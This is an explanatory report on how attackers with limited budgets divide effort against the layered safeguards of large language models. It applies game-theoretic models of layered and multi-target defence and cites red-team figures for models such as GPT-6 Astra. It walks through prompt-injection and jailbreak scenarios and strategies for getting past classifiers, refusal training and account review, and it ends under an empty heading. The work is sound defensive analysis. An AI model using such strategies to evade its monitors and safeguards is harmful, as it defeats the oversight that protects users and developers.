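# How attackers with limited resources divide their effort against layered defences of large language models

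## The attacker, the layers and the budget

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, can help with almost anything people write about. That includes a few things its developer wants it to refuse, like making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. No single safeguard reliably stops such uses, so developers combine several, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. Each safeguard is a layer, such as a filter on what users type, the model's training to refuse, or a check on what the model writes or does.

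There are two main kinds of attack on these systems. A jailbreak is an input that a user uses to get a model to give help it is meant to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. It diverts the model from its user's task, and the user is usually the victim.

An attacker with limited means, such as a few hundred dollars, a free weekend and three accounts, has to decide whether to concentrate on one layer or work on all of them, and whether to perfect one attack or try a hundred crude ones. The best division of effort depends on how the layers fail and what the attacker wants.

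### How far developers rely on layers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers the safeguards that members use or are researching, both in the model and in the system around it, and their known limits. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set thresholds for capabilities that could enable serious harm, and a developer adds safeguards once a model crosses one.

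OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which preceded the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes the company's approach to cyber misuse as a stack of trained refusals, safety classifiers around the model, offline detection and disruption of threats. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies the phrase "defense in depth" to the whole life of a model, from sandboxed research to public release. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show that a layer can be separated from the model it protects. They share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and reserves Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Those safeguards include classifiers, which Anthropic describes as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous cybersecurity uses.

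*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a paper from outside the major laboratories, also describes them as converging on defence in depth, with OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation covering user inputs, tool interactions and final outputs.

### A harmful request in a chat system

*SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, sorts defences largely by whether they act on the input, the model's training or the output. If a user asks a chatbot for help with a dangerous pathogen, an input filter checks the request before the model answers. The filter has only the prompt or, at most, the prompt and the conversation so far. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends checking the conversation as well, because a user can spread a harmful purpose over several turns, and warns that indirect phrasing often gets past text filters. If the filter misses the request, the model receives it, but no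 harm has happened yet.

The model can draw on the whole conversation and any instructions from the developer. If its refusal training fails, it starts to write the harmful answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers as a further safeguard for higher-risk uses. These monitor the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. When they find a suspicious pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

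An output classifier then reads the answer and can catch harmful text even when the question looked innocent. If it misses harmful text, the user receives it. OpenAI combines much of this checking in a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier looks for sensitive topics in the conversation and sends whatever it flags to a guard model, a separate language model that classifies content as allowed or harmful. In OpenAI's monitor, the guard model also blocks the most harmful content.

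Account review happens after an answer has been sent and cannot take it back, but it can use the account's record over many conversations. OpenAI says a suspicious account may face extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of some capabilities, suspension or a ban. When this layer fails, the attacker keeps the account and can continue learning from it.

A developer could make each of these layers stricter, but stricter layers cause more false refusals, in which the system blocks or refuses harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. The defender's resources are therefore limited too, partly by how many false refusals legitimate users will tolerate.

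### An injected instruction in an agent

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by browsing, running code or sending messages. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, and an attacker has planted an instruction there to send the user's files elsewhere. A content filter scans the page as it comes in. If the filter misses the instruction, the model reads it along with the rest of the page.

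The model has to distinguish the page's contents from what its user wants. OpenAI trains for this by running an automated attacker against the model, and reports that average per-query resistance to such indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. When the model fails, it proposes a harmful action, which an action check can still block. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model evaluates certain commands that would run outside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, and blocks the unsafe ones. Such a check can block a dangerous command without recognising the injection, but if the check fails, the command runs.

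Human approval is the last step for consequential actions such as a purchase. The person knows better than any classifier what they asked for, but if they approve the action without checking it, no later layer can stop it. OpenAI's confirmation policy is an instruction to the model about when to stop and ask, so an injection that has already taken over the model might also keep it from asking. In that case the model and the human check fail together. The command check in Codex is less vulnerable to this because the software around the model enforces it.

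Other safeguards limit damage without detecting attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) lists, alongside safety training, sandboxing and configurable network access, which limit what a hijacked agent can reach.

### What an attacker spends

An attacker's most obvious limited resource is queries. An attack success rate is the share of attempted harmful tasks on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget, and it means little without that budget. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran 1,810 selected prompt injections against Astra. It put the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario at 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also accounts for repeated attempts in its own tests of long conversations, where the model passes only if it withstands all n of the attacker's attempts.

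Computing power matters once the attacker automates the search. One measured part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or roughly 23 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip (own arithmetic). The figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot.

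Working out why an attack failed takes time and skill. The four private firms that tested Astra's safeguards received feedback on which stage had blocked them, but still found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. An ordinary user who gets a refusal may have to guess which layer produced it, which takes more time and queries.

Attackers can spend money on queries, computing, labour and accounts, and researchers can estimate how much a successful attack on a benchmark costs. Attackers lose accounts when the developer bans them. Some accounts are also more valuable than others, because verified users of OpenAI's trusted-access programmes can get help that other users cannot, so the company includes stolen trusted identities in its threat model.

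Exposure to detection differs from the rest of the budget because a clumsy early attempt can make later ones harder. OpenAI, for example, applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. A model of attack that counts every query equally against the budget omits this effect.

### One request through every layer, or any weak spot

An attacker who wants an answer to one particular harmful request has to get past every layer that can block the request or the answer. Work on the input filter is wasted if the output classifier stops the answer. This attacker can put more effort into some layers than others but cannot ignore any.

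An attacker who would be happy with any success has a much easier task, because they can search across requests, techniques, victims or even companies for a weak point in the defence. A criminal who sends the same injected email to ten thousand people's assistants does not care whose assistant obeys. The choice of company seems to matter a good deal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the results of running the same attacks under the same conditions against four leading models. The tests found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest models and none on the two strongest. An attacker who does not mind which model helps therefore has little reason to attack the two strongest.

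Real attackers often do some of both, picking a weakly defended target and then working through its layers. A universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, combines the two aims more closely because its finder can reuse it after the initial effort of getting through the layers. OpenAI considers it likely that some exist for any deep learning model, and aims to make finding them take a lot of resources.

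Some harmful projects require an attacker to get past the defences many times. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer, because it hypothesises that a would-be attacker needs repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If that is right, one jailbroken answer is of little use to the attacker, who would gain much more from a reusable method. OpenAI's cyber threat model includes a case that is difficult for any theory of layered defence, in which a user assembles a harmful workflow from steps that are each permissible. Every layer works as designed in this case, and the harm is visible only when someone compares activity across sessions and accounts.

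### The multiplication rule

Write p for the pass probability of a layer, the chance that an attack gets through it. The multiplication rule is the claim that the chance of getting through all the layers is the product of their pass probabilities. Take three layers, each of which an attack passes 10% of the time. Then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Three mediocre safeguards seem to make one excellent one, which is much of the appeal of defence in depth.

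The sum holds only if the layers fail independently, so that getting past one doesn't change the chance of getting past the next. At the opposite extreme, the same one attack in ten beats all three layers, and the chance of getting through is 10%, a hundred times higher than if the layers were independent. Researchers use the failure correlation, written φ, to measure where a real pair of layers falls between these extremes. The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) is a warning against assuming that φ is zero. OpenAI evidently thinks independence takes deliberate effort, since it trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

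An attack's chance of getting through also depends on how the parts connect. In OpenAI's two-tier monitor, the guard model examines only what the fast classifier flags, so an attack gets through if the classifier misses it or if the guard model clears it after it is flagged. If each tier misses 10% of the attacks it examines, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% get through, whereas multiplying the two error rates would give 1% (own arithmetic, with invented error rates). This design makes sense because running the slower guard model on everything would be expensive. But the two tiers count as one layer in the multiplication, with a higher miss rate than either tier would have alone.

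A second assumption is that the attack stays fixed. A layer's pass probability depends on the set of attacks it faces, and an adaptive attacker changes that set by adjusting the attack to the defence in place. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model alone responded safely to 94.3% of a mixed set of severe biology prompts drawn from synthetic data, testing and real use. On prompts that attacking models had written to beat earlier GPT models, it refused only 10.3% of the severe biology requests. The layer's pass probability rose from about 6% to about 90% (own arithmetic). The two tests differ in more than the attacker's effort, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large to ignore. Astra refused 98.2% of the same prompts, though they were not written to target Astra.

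The multiplication rule also treats success as all or nothing. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which gives 0 to 3 points each for the capability gained, its scope, the ease of using the jailbreak and the ease of finding it. A capability score of 0 means that the attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer, while 3 means help close to that of a model with no safeguards. An attacker may sensibly settle for a 1 that takes little effort over a 3 that takes a lot, and the rule can't represent that choice.

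Even when all its assumptions hold, the rule gives the odds for only one request. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent requests, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and who doesn't care which one works, has a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once (own arithmetic).

### Games, best responses and equilibria

Many models of the problem are games, because each side adjusts to the other. In mathematics, a game is defined by who chooses, what each can choose, and what each gets from every combination of choices. A best response is the choice that gives one side its best result against a given choice by the other. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

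Suppose a developer has a chat product and a coding product but can closely review only one of them on any day. An attack succeeds only on the product that isn't reviewed. Success is worth 3 to the attacker on chat and 1 on coding, and the developer loses the same amount. If the developer always reviews chat, the attacker's best response is to attack coding and gain 1. The developer's best response is then to review coding, which makes chat the attacker's best target again. This cycle repeats, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

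The developer and the attacker reach an equilibrium when both choose at random. The developer reviews chat with probability 3/4 and coding otherwise, while the attacker targets chat with probability 1/4 and coding otherwise. Attacking chat yields 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average, and attacking coding yields 1 × 3/4 = 0.75, so the attacker cannot do better by shifting effort. The developer likewise loses 0.75 on average whichever product it reviews. The attacker mostly targets coding, the less valuable product, because the developer mostly guards chat.

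Security researchers often also assume that the defender moves first. Models with this assumption are called Stackelberg security games, and *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying them to AI. The defender commits to a policy for using limited resources, possibly a random one, and the attacker observes the policy and picks a single target. American air marshals and the US Coast Guard have used these games to plan patrols. The paper reports no experiments on AI, and it concerns auditing, evaluation and the choice of models more than stacks of filters. In discussing audits of training data, Kim and colleagues concede that attackers will rarely observe a whole policy, but they defend the assumption as cautious. In the example above, the developer loses nothing if the attacker learns of the three-in-four rule, because the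 attacker still averages 0.75 as long as the day's draw stays secret.

These games commonly assume that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chose and whether the defender was protecting it. This assumption suits language models less well, because a universal jailbreak that works against one target reduces the effort needed to attack the next.

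## Models in which an attack must pass every layer

The mathematics that best fits an attacker who must pass every layer to get one particular answer comes from the defence of ordinary computer networks. In *Resource allocation in two-layered cyber-defense*, Atkinson and Kress (2023) model a company that keeps its sensitive files on an inner network and its mail server, which must connect to the internet, in a buffer zone outside it. An intruder who wants the files must break into the buffer zone and then into the inner network. The defender wins by catching the intruder at either step.

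Atkinson and Kress prove their results for an idealised contest. They had no data to estimate its parameters, which they say are typically classified, and they don't discuss language models. How well the results apply to a chatbot's safeguards depends on several assumptions, some of which look doubtful.

### A race at each layer

The attacker and the defender each have a fixed budget of money and skilled people. The attacker puts a share y₁ of its budget into layer 1 and y₂ into layer 2, and the defender puts in x₁ and x₂. Each side's shares add up to 1 because the budget has no other use in the model.

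At each layer, the attacker tries to break through before the defender notices. This set-up comes from the stochastic duel, a military model in which two shooters fire at each other until one scores a hit. The time the attacker needs to break through and the time the defender needs to notice are both random and memoryless, so an attacker who has worked for a week without success is no closer to breaking through than on the first day. Doubling the attacker's effort at a layer halves the expected time to break through it.

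Suppose the attacker's effort at a layer produces breakthroughs at an average rate of μy per day, and the defender's produces detections at λx per day. The chance that a breakthrough comes first is its share of the combined rate, μy/(μy + λx). With rates of two and one per day, the attacker wins two races in three. Dividing through by λ gives the pass probability

p = αy / (αy + x),

where α = μ/λ is the effectiveness ratio, attacker strength divided by defender strength at that layer. The ratio covers both skill and the size of the budget, so an attacker who hires twice as many equally good people doubles α everywhere. If the layers are independent,

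P(attacker wins) = α₁y₁/(α₁y₁ + x₁) × α₂y₂/(α₂y₂ + x₂),

with one more factor for each further layer. This is the multiplication rule again, except that the pass probabilities now depend on what each side spends.

The race model fits account review better than input filters, since an attacker needs a working jailbreak before the developer bans the account. An input filter returns its result at once, and a user who gets a refusal can usually rephrase and try again, whereas in the race model a single detection ends the attack. For filters, it is safer to ignore timing and read the formula as a rule for turning relative effort into odds. Economists who study conflict already use it that way. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, calls this kind of ratio the most common formula for a contest.

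### The attacker's best response

If the attacker puts no effort into a layer, that layer's factor is zero and so is the whole product. The attacker therefore has to put some effort into every layer, but this doesn't determine how evenly to divide the effort.

The formula implies that a little extra effort at a layer raises the attacker's overall chance, in proportional terms, by x/(y(αy + x)) per unit. At a defended layer this grows without limit as y shrinks, so a badly neglected layer is always the best place for the next bit of effort. The attacker should keep moving effort until the gain is the same everywhere. For two layers, Atkinson and Kress find the exact answer:

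y₁ = [√(x₁x₂(α₁ + x₁)(α₂ + x₂)) − x₁(α₂ + x₂)] / (α₁x₂ − α₂x₁),

or one half when the denominator is zero.

The attacker's best split is often close to even. If the ratios are 1.25 at layer 1 and 0.25 at layer 2, the attacker is relatively five times as strong at layer 1. Against a defender who can bring full strength to both layers, the attacker does best by putting 43% of their effort into layer 1 and 57% into layer 2 (own arithmetic). Atkinson and Kress show the near-even pattern only for this kind of defender, and a lopsided defence weakens it. If both ratios are 1 and the defender puts 90% of its effort into layer 1, the attacker does best by putting about 70% there, which wins 33% of the time, compared with 30% for an even split (own arithmetic).

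### The defender's best response

The defender needs only one detection and so can afford to concentrate. To minimise the attacker's chance, the defender has to make the product of the two denominators, (α₁y₁ + x₁)(α₂y₂ + x₂), as large as possible. The sum of these two factors is fixed, because x₁ + x₂ = 1, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The defender therefore tops up the layer where the attacker's effective strength αy is lower until the factors match, which gives

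x₁ = (α₂y₂ − α₁y₁ + 1) / 2.

If the attacker's effective strengths at the two layers differ by 1 or more, the budget can at most close the gap, so all of it should go to the layer where the attacker is weaker.

Suppose the ratios are 4 and 1 and the attacker splits evenly, giving effective strengths of 2 and 0.5. The defender should put everything into layer 2 and leave layer 1 unguarded. The attacker then wins 33% of the time, compared with 40% against an even defence (own arithmetic). Reinforcing the better safeguard and giving up on the worse one goes against the usual advice to fix the weakest link, but it works here because an attack must pass both layers to succeed.

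But the attacker may divide their effort differently in response. Once they learn that layer 1 is unguarded, they can put nearly all their effort into layer 2 and win close to 50% of the time. A developer should expect this if outsiders can probe its safeguards.

### When both sides choose

Now suppose both sides choose their shares without seeing the other's. Atkinson and Kress prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, in which both sides choose the same shares:

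xᵢ = yᵢ = [1/(αᵢ + 1)] / [the sum of 1/(αⱼ + 1) over all layers].

If both sides put the same share x of their effort into a layer, the shares cancel and the attacker passes with probability α/(α + 1). A little more effort from either side then changes that probability by a proportion of 1/(x(α + 1)) per unit added. Neither side can gain by moving effort if this value is the same at every layer, which requires x to be proportional to 1/(α + 1). Since 1/(α + 1) is also the chance that the layer stops the attack, both sides spend most on the layers most likely to stop it. The attacker's chance of passing every layer is the product of the α/(α + 1) terms.

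In an invented example, an output classifier, refusal training and an input filter have ratios of 1, 2 and 4. The terms 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5 give shares of about 0.48, 0.32 and 0.19, and the attacker wins with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 0.267. The table, calculated for this report, gives the attacker's chances of winning if the attacker divides effort differently while the defender keeps to the equilibrium.

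| Attacker's shares (classifier, refusals, filter) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.32, 0.19 (equilibrium) | 0.267 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.240 |
| 0.19, 0.32, 0.48 | 0.173 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.161 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.062 |
| Everything on one layer | 0 |

An attacker who splits effort evenly across the layers loses only a tenth of their chance of success. They lose much more by putting too little effort into a layer, especially the hardest one. The defender can also depart somewhat from the best split without much harm, since an even defence raises the chance of an attacker who knows about it only to 0.278 (own arithmetic).

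A richer attacker should divide their effort in almost the same way. Doubling the budget doubles every ratio and raises the chance of winning from 0.267 to 0.474, but the best shares move only to 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17 (own arithmetic). There is also a limit to how much effort either side should concentrate on one layer. In Atkinson and Kress's seven-layer example, the attacker is nearly powerless at one layer and has a ratio of 8 at each of the others. Both sides put 60% of their effort into that one layer and 40% into the other six.

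The defender can publish these shares without losing anything, because the attacker's best reply is to match them. But a developer who can review only one of two products each day has to keep the day's choice secret. Atkinson and Kress distinguish their model from Colonel Blotto games, in which the two sides fight over several battlefields at once.

### A prize after the first layer

In the models described so far, the attacker wins everything or nothing. Atkinson and Kress also consider an intruder who can stop after layer 1 and keep a partial reward D, where the full prize is worth 1. For example, a hacker might download the company's email and leave. An intruder who continues and gets caught at layer 2 loses D as well.

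If D is small, the attacker ignores it. To find the point where this changes, set both ratios to 1. Each side puts half its effort into each layer, and the attacker wins with probability 0.25. An attacker who instead put everything into layer 1 would pass it with probability 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.667 and collect D. This is the better choice once 0.667 × D exceeds 0.25, which happens when D is above 0.375. In general the threshold is

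α₂/(α₂ + 1) × (α₁ + α₂ + 1)/(α₁ + α₂ + 2).

The threshold depends mainly on α₂. If α₂ is 4 and α₁ stays at 1, the threshold rises to 0.69 (own arithmetic), because an attacker who is strong at the inner layer has less reason to settle for the smaller prize.

Above the threshold, the attacker sometimes stops at layer 1 and sometimes goes on to the inner layer. If the attacker always stopped, the defender would put all its effort into layer 1 and leave the inner layer open. With D = 0.5 and both ratios at 1, the attacker attacks only layer 1 about 62% of the time, and the defender moves 78% of its effort there (own arithmetic). The attacker's average reward rises only from 0.25 to 0.28.

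This extension probably suits agents better than chat. An attacker might use an injected instruction to make an agent reveal something minor in its reply, or might go on to have it attempt a payment and risk exposing the whole attack. In a chat, getting past the input filter alone gains the attacker nothing. A user who accepts a vaguer answer, one that would score low on the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for jailbreaks, still has to pass every layer, but has chosen an easier goal, with a higher α throughout.

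The assumption that an attacker who fails at layer 2 forfeits D is also doubtful, because a developer cannot take back text that a user has already read. If the attacker keeps D, the average reward becomes p₁ × (D + (1 − D) × p₂). Another of the paper's extensions has the same form, but replaces D with the chance q that passing layer 1 is enough. This could happen if, for instance, an employee had emailed themselves a secret file, leaving a copy on the mail server.

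Effort then moves towards layer 1. With both ratios at 1, each side puts (1 + q)/2 of its effort there, and the attacker wins with probability (1 + q)/4. When q is 0.5, each side puts 75% of its effort into layer 1 and the attacker wins with probability 0.375. If q is high enough, an attacker facing a fixed defence may spend nothing on layer 2. For an agent, q is roughly the chance that a hijacked model can reach what the attacker wants without triggering a further check. Sandboxing and limits on network access reduce q.

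### Effort that works at every layer

The equilibrium assumes that effort spent on one layer is useless at the next. Atkinson and Kress acknowledge that people who can hack the first layer may be able to hack the second, and they work through cases in which one side can reuse all its effort. When both ratios are 1 and the attacker can use their full strength at both layers, the defender's best reply is still an even split. The attacker then passes each layer with probability 2/3 and both with probability 0.44, up from 0.25 (own arithmetic). If instead only the defender can reuse effort, the attacker's chance of passing both falls to 0.11.

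The difference grows with the number of layers. In the table, every ratio is 1 and the defender spreads a fixed budget evenly across the layers (own calculations).

| Layers | Attacker must divide effort | Attacker can reuse effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.39 |

When the attacker must divide their effort, each new layer halves their chance of success, even though the defender's total budget stays the same. Both sides can put less into each layer, but the attacker has to get through all of them. If the attacker can reuse effort across layers, extra layers add very little protection, and the chance of success never falls below about 0.37. In this model, most of the value of splitting a fixed budget into layers therefore comes from making the attacker do different kinds of work. A developer who adds money for each new layer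 does better than the right-hand column suggests.

Someone attacking a language model can divide the work of designing queries among the layers, but not the queries themselves, because each chat query goes to the whole stack. Wording that hides a harmful purpose may fool both an input filter and the model's refusal training. A guard model is itself a language model, so experience in fooling it plausibly helps with fooling the model it protects, and vice versa.

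However, a method that gets an attack past one layer can hinder it at another. A disguise heavy enough to get past a filter may leave the model unable to give a useful answer. An output classifier reads text that the attacker controls only indirectly, and getting past an activation classifier or a command check requires different work again. A stack made only of safeguards that read text is probably closer to the right-hand column than a mixed stack is.

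### Strengths that neither side knows

Both sides in the model know every effectiveness ratio. Atkinson and Kress reasonably argue that a ratio should be easier to estimate than the two strengths behind it, but it is still hard to estimate for a safeguard on a language model. A developer can measure how often test attacks pass a layer, which gives the odds p/(1 − p). These odds equal αy/x, so the developer must also know how much effort each side made to work out α.

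The ratio also depends heavily on who is attacking. In OpenAI's two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals, a prompt's odds of getting past them were more than a hundred times higher when attacking models wrote the prompts than on the mixed set (own arithmetic). The comparison is rough, but a developer that used the mixed set to divide its budget could have got the split badly wrong.

Attackers usually know even less, because a refusal may not reveal which layer produced it. In the three-layer example, this ignorance does little harm to an attacker who spreads effort evenly, which still gives 0.240. An attacker who confidently gets the order of difficulty backwards does worse, with 0.173. Atkinson and Kress leave games with hidden strengths to future work, along with games in which the two sides learn between attempts.

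### Returns that are not proportional

The formula also requires that doubling the effort at a layer doubles the rate of breakthroughs, which probably isn't true of the search for a jailbreak. An attacker may find nothing in the first twenty hours, then make one discovery that opens the layer, after which further work adds little. Atkinson and Kress mention that heavier effort at a layer might make an attacker easier to detect, which seems likely for someone sending thousands of suspicious queries from one account.

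Hausken allows for steeper returns by raising each side's effort to a power m, so that with equal strengths the pass probability becomes yᵐ/(yᵐ + xᵐ). An attacker who makes twice the defender's effort passes two times in three when m is 1, and eight times in nine when m is 3 (own arithmetic). As m approaches infinity, the probability that the side making more effort at a layer wins there approaches 1.

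Steeper returns can eliminate the equilibrium. Suppose m = 2, the two layers have equal strengths, and both sides split their effort evenly, so the attacker wins with probability 0.25. If the defender moves all its effort to layer 1, the attacker is certain to pass layer 2 but passes layer 1 with probability only 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.20 (own arithmetic). The defender gains by moving, so the even split is no longer stable. The attacker would then want to move effort to layer 1 as well, which would give the defender a reason to move again.

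A related problem appears when effort costs money and either side can stay out. In *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, a comment on Hausken's work of the same main title, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) show that his proposed solution often leaves one side worse off than if it had done nothing, so it cannot be an equilibrium in those cases. They list some twenty later papers that relied on his solution to treat an even split across identical targets as optimal.

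They also cite Clark and Konrad's result that, for m = 1 and equal costs, a stable fixed division exists only if the side that must win all n targets values winning at least n − 1 times as much as its opponent does. With three layers, the attacker would have to value success at least twice as much as the developer values preventing it. Otherwise, any equilibrium involves randomising.

Which version applies depends on the attacker. A hobbyist with a free weekend is close to the fixed-budget attacker in Atkinson and Kress, since the time has few other uses. A criminal who pays for queries and can abandon the attack is closer to the attacker in Kovenock and Roberson, and a defender should not expect that person to divide effort among the layers in predictable proportions.

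### Trying the hardest layer first

Engineers call a system "series" if one broken component brings it down and "parallel" if it fails only when every component does. A stack of safeguards is parallel from the defender's side, but Atkinson and Kress call it series because the attacker has to succeed at each layer in turn. In *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values*, Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani (2005) found that the best defence depends on this structure, the cost-effectiveness of protection, and the attacker's goals and constraints. Hausken describes their model as one in which an attack's chance of success depends only on the defender's spending.

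In *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, Azaiez and Bier (2004) also consider the order of attack. Their attacker can attempt each component once, at a cost, and wants to minimise the average total cost. An attacker who must disable every component can give up after the first failed attempt, so the best component to attack first is the one with the lowest ratio of attack cost to probability of surviving the attack. If the costs are equal, this is the component most likely to survive.

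Suppose two layers each cost $10 to attack, and the attacks succeed 20% and 80% of the time. An attacker who stops after a failure spends an average of 10 + 0.2 × 10 = $12 when starting with the harder layer and 10 + 0.8 × 10 = $18 when starting with the easier one (own arithmetic). The chance of passing both layers is 16% in either order.

In Azaiez and Bier's model, the defender wants to make an attack as expensive as possible. If attack costs start out equal and each dollar of defence raises them by the same amount at any layer, the defender should add to the strongest layer first. Stronger layers also get more in Atkinson and Kress's equilibrium. However, Azaiez and Bier doubt that their approach suits computer attacks, whose cost to the attacker may be negligible.

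A chat system restricts the order in which an attacker can attempt the layers, because an input filter checks the request before the model sees it. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked them could still work on the hardest one first and give up early if they cannot get past it.

### Layers that fail together

All these models multiply pass probabilities, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. Hausken suggests merging components that depend strongly on each other until the remaining ones are close to independent. With three independent layers and every ratio at 1, the attacker's equilibrium chance of passing them all is 0.125. If two of the layers always fail on the same attacks, they count as one and the chance rises to 0.25. If all three do, it rises to 0.5 (own arithmetic).

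Reusable effort reduces the work needed to prepare an attack on several layers, whereas correlated failures raise the chance of passing them all, even after attacker and defender have fixed how they divide their effort. The same flaw can cause both, for example if a developer trains two safeguards on the same examples and leaves the same gap in each. OpenAI's confirmation policy for agents can fail together with the model's own resistance to injections, so the two are obvious candidates for merging into one layer. There is a stronger case for treating the command check in Codex as a separate layer.

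## Models in which one weak point is enough

Suppose a criminal wants help with malware and doesn't care which of a company's five products provides it. An extra layer on one product makes it harder to break, but a sixth product gives the criminal another place to try. Game models with separate targets therefore lead to different advice from those with layers.

### The Colonel Blotto game

The oldest of these games is Colonel Blotto, which the mathematician Émile Borel formulated in 1921. Two players each divide a fixed budget among several contests without seeing the other's choices. Whoever puts more into a contest wins it, and each player's score is the total value of the contests won. Borel solved the game for equal budgets and three equal contests. According to Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, no one solved the case of unequal budgets and three or more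 equal contests until the economist Brian Roberson did in 2006.

Suppose the criminal has 3 days of skilled work to spend, the developer has 10, and the five products are equally valuable. If the developer spends 2 days on each product, the criminal can win one by putting all 3 days into it. If the criminal instead spread the 3 days evenly, each product would get 0.6 of a day and the criminal would lose all five. The weaker side therefore has to abandon some contests to be strong in others. It also has to choose which ones at random, because a developer who knew which product would be attacked could put more than 3 days into defending it.

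Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, gives the corrected equilibrium for an attacker this weak. Write A for the attacker's budget, B for the developer's and n for the number of contests. If A/B lies between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, the attacker spends nothing on any given contest with probability 1 − 2/n. Otherwise, the effort there is equally likely to be any amount up to the whole of A. The attacker's average share of the contests is

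2/n − 2B/(n²A).

In the example, A/B is 0.3, which lies between 0.25 and 0.4. The attacker can follow the rule by picking two of the five products at random and splitting the 3 days between them at a random point. The attacker then wins 0.4 − 0.267 = 13.3% of the products on average, or two-thirds of a product. The developer puts 3 days into any given product with probability 1/3 and otherwise a random amount below 3, for an average of 2 days (own arithmetic). This is better for the developer than a fixed 2 days each, because an attacker who knew about the fixed split would win a whole product.

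Against this varied defence, an even split would work just as well for the attacker, because each extra hour adds the same chance of winning at any product. The attacker abandons products at random to stop the developer from adapting. If the attacker always split evenly, the developer could successfully defend all five products with little more than 3 days' work.

In Blotto, the side that makes even slightly more effort is certain to win. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call this the auction rule and suggest it for contests where chance matters little. They contrast it with the lottery rule, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Atkinson and Kress's formula for layers is a version of the lottery rule. Finding a jailbreak involves a lot of luck, so Blotto is probably a better guide to why weak attackers concentrate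 their effort than to how often they win.

### Budgets that hold on average

The General Lotto game relaxes one rule of Blotto by requiring each side to keep to its budget only on average. An attacker could therefore do nothing one month and spend twice the usual effort the next. This makes the game much easier to solve. Paarporn and Marden (2026) state in *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* that a weaker side with budget A wins a share A/(2B) of the total value against a stronger side with budget B.

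Suppose the contests are equal and the stronger side's effort in each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2B/n, which averages B/n. An effort of x by the weaker side then wins with probability nx/(2B). The weaker side's efforts add up to A on average, so it wins an average of nA/(2B) of the n contests, or a share of A/(2B), and it cannot raise that share by dividing its effort differently.

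When the attacker has 3 days and the defender has 10, the share is 15%, slightly more than the 13.3% under strict budgets. The attacker abandons each product with probability 1 − A/B, or 70%, and otherwise spends a random amount of up to 4 days on it (own arithmetic). A flexible budget is realistic for a criminal group that can save money for a later campaign, but less so for someone with one free weekend.

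Paarporn and Marden also study a player who can put effort into only one contest at a time, which fits an attacker working alone. In their example, three contests are worth 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the total. If the two budgets are equal, the restricted player wins 30% of the value on average, compared with 50% for a player who can divide effort freely. The restriction matters much less to a poor attacker. A player with a tenth of the other side's budget wins between 4.1% and 5% with the restriction and 5% without it.

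The restricted player's choice of contest also depends on the budget. With a quarter of the opponent's budget or less, the player attacks the least valuable contest 55% of the time and the most valuable one only 18% of the time, because the opponent guards the valuable ones more heavily. With 1.5 times the opponent's budget, the player attacks only the most valuable contest. If attackers behave like this, a developer could see mostly petty misuse even when some attackers want its models' most dangerous capabilities.

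### Needing one success or all of them

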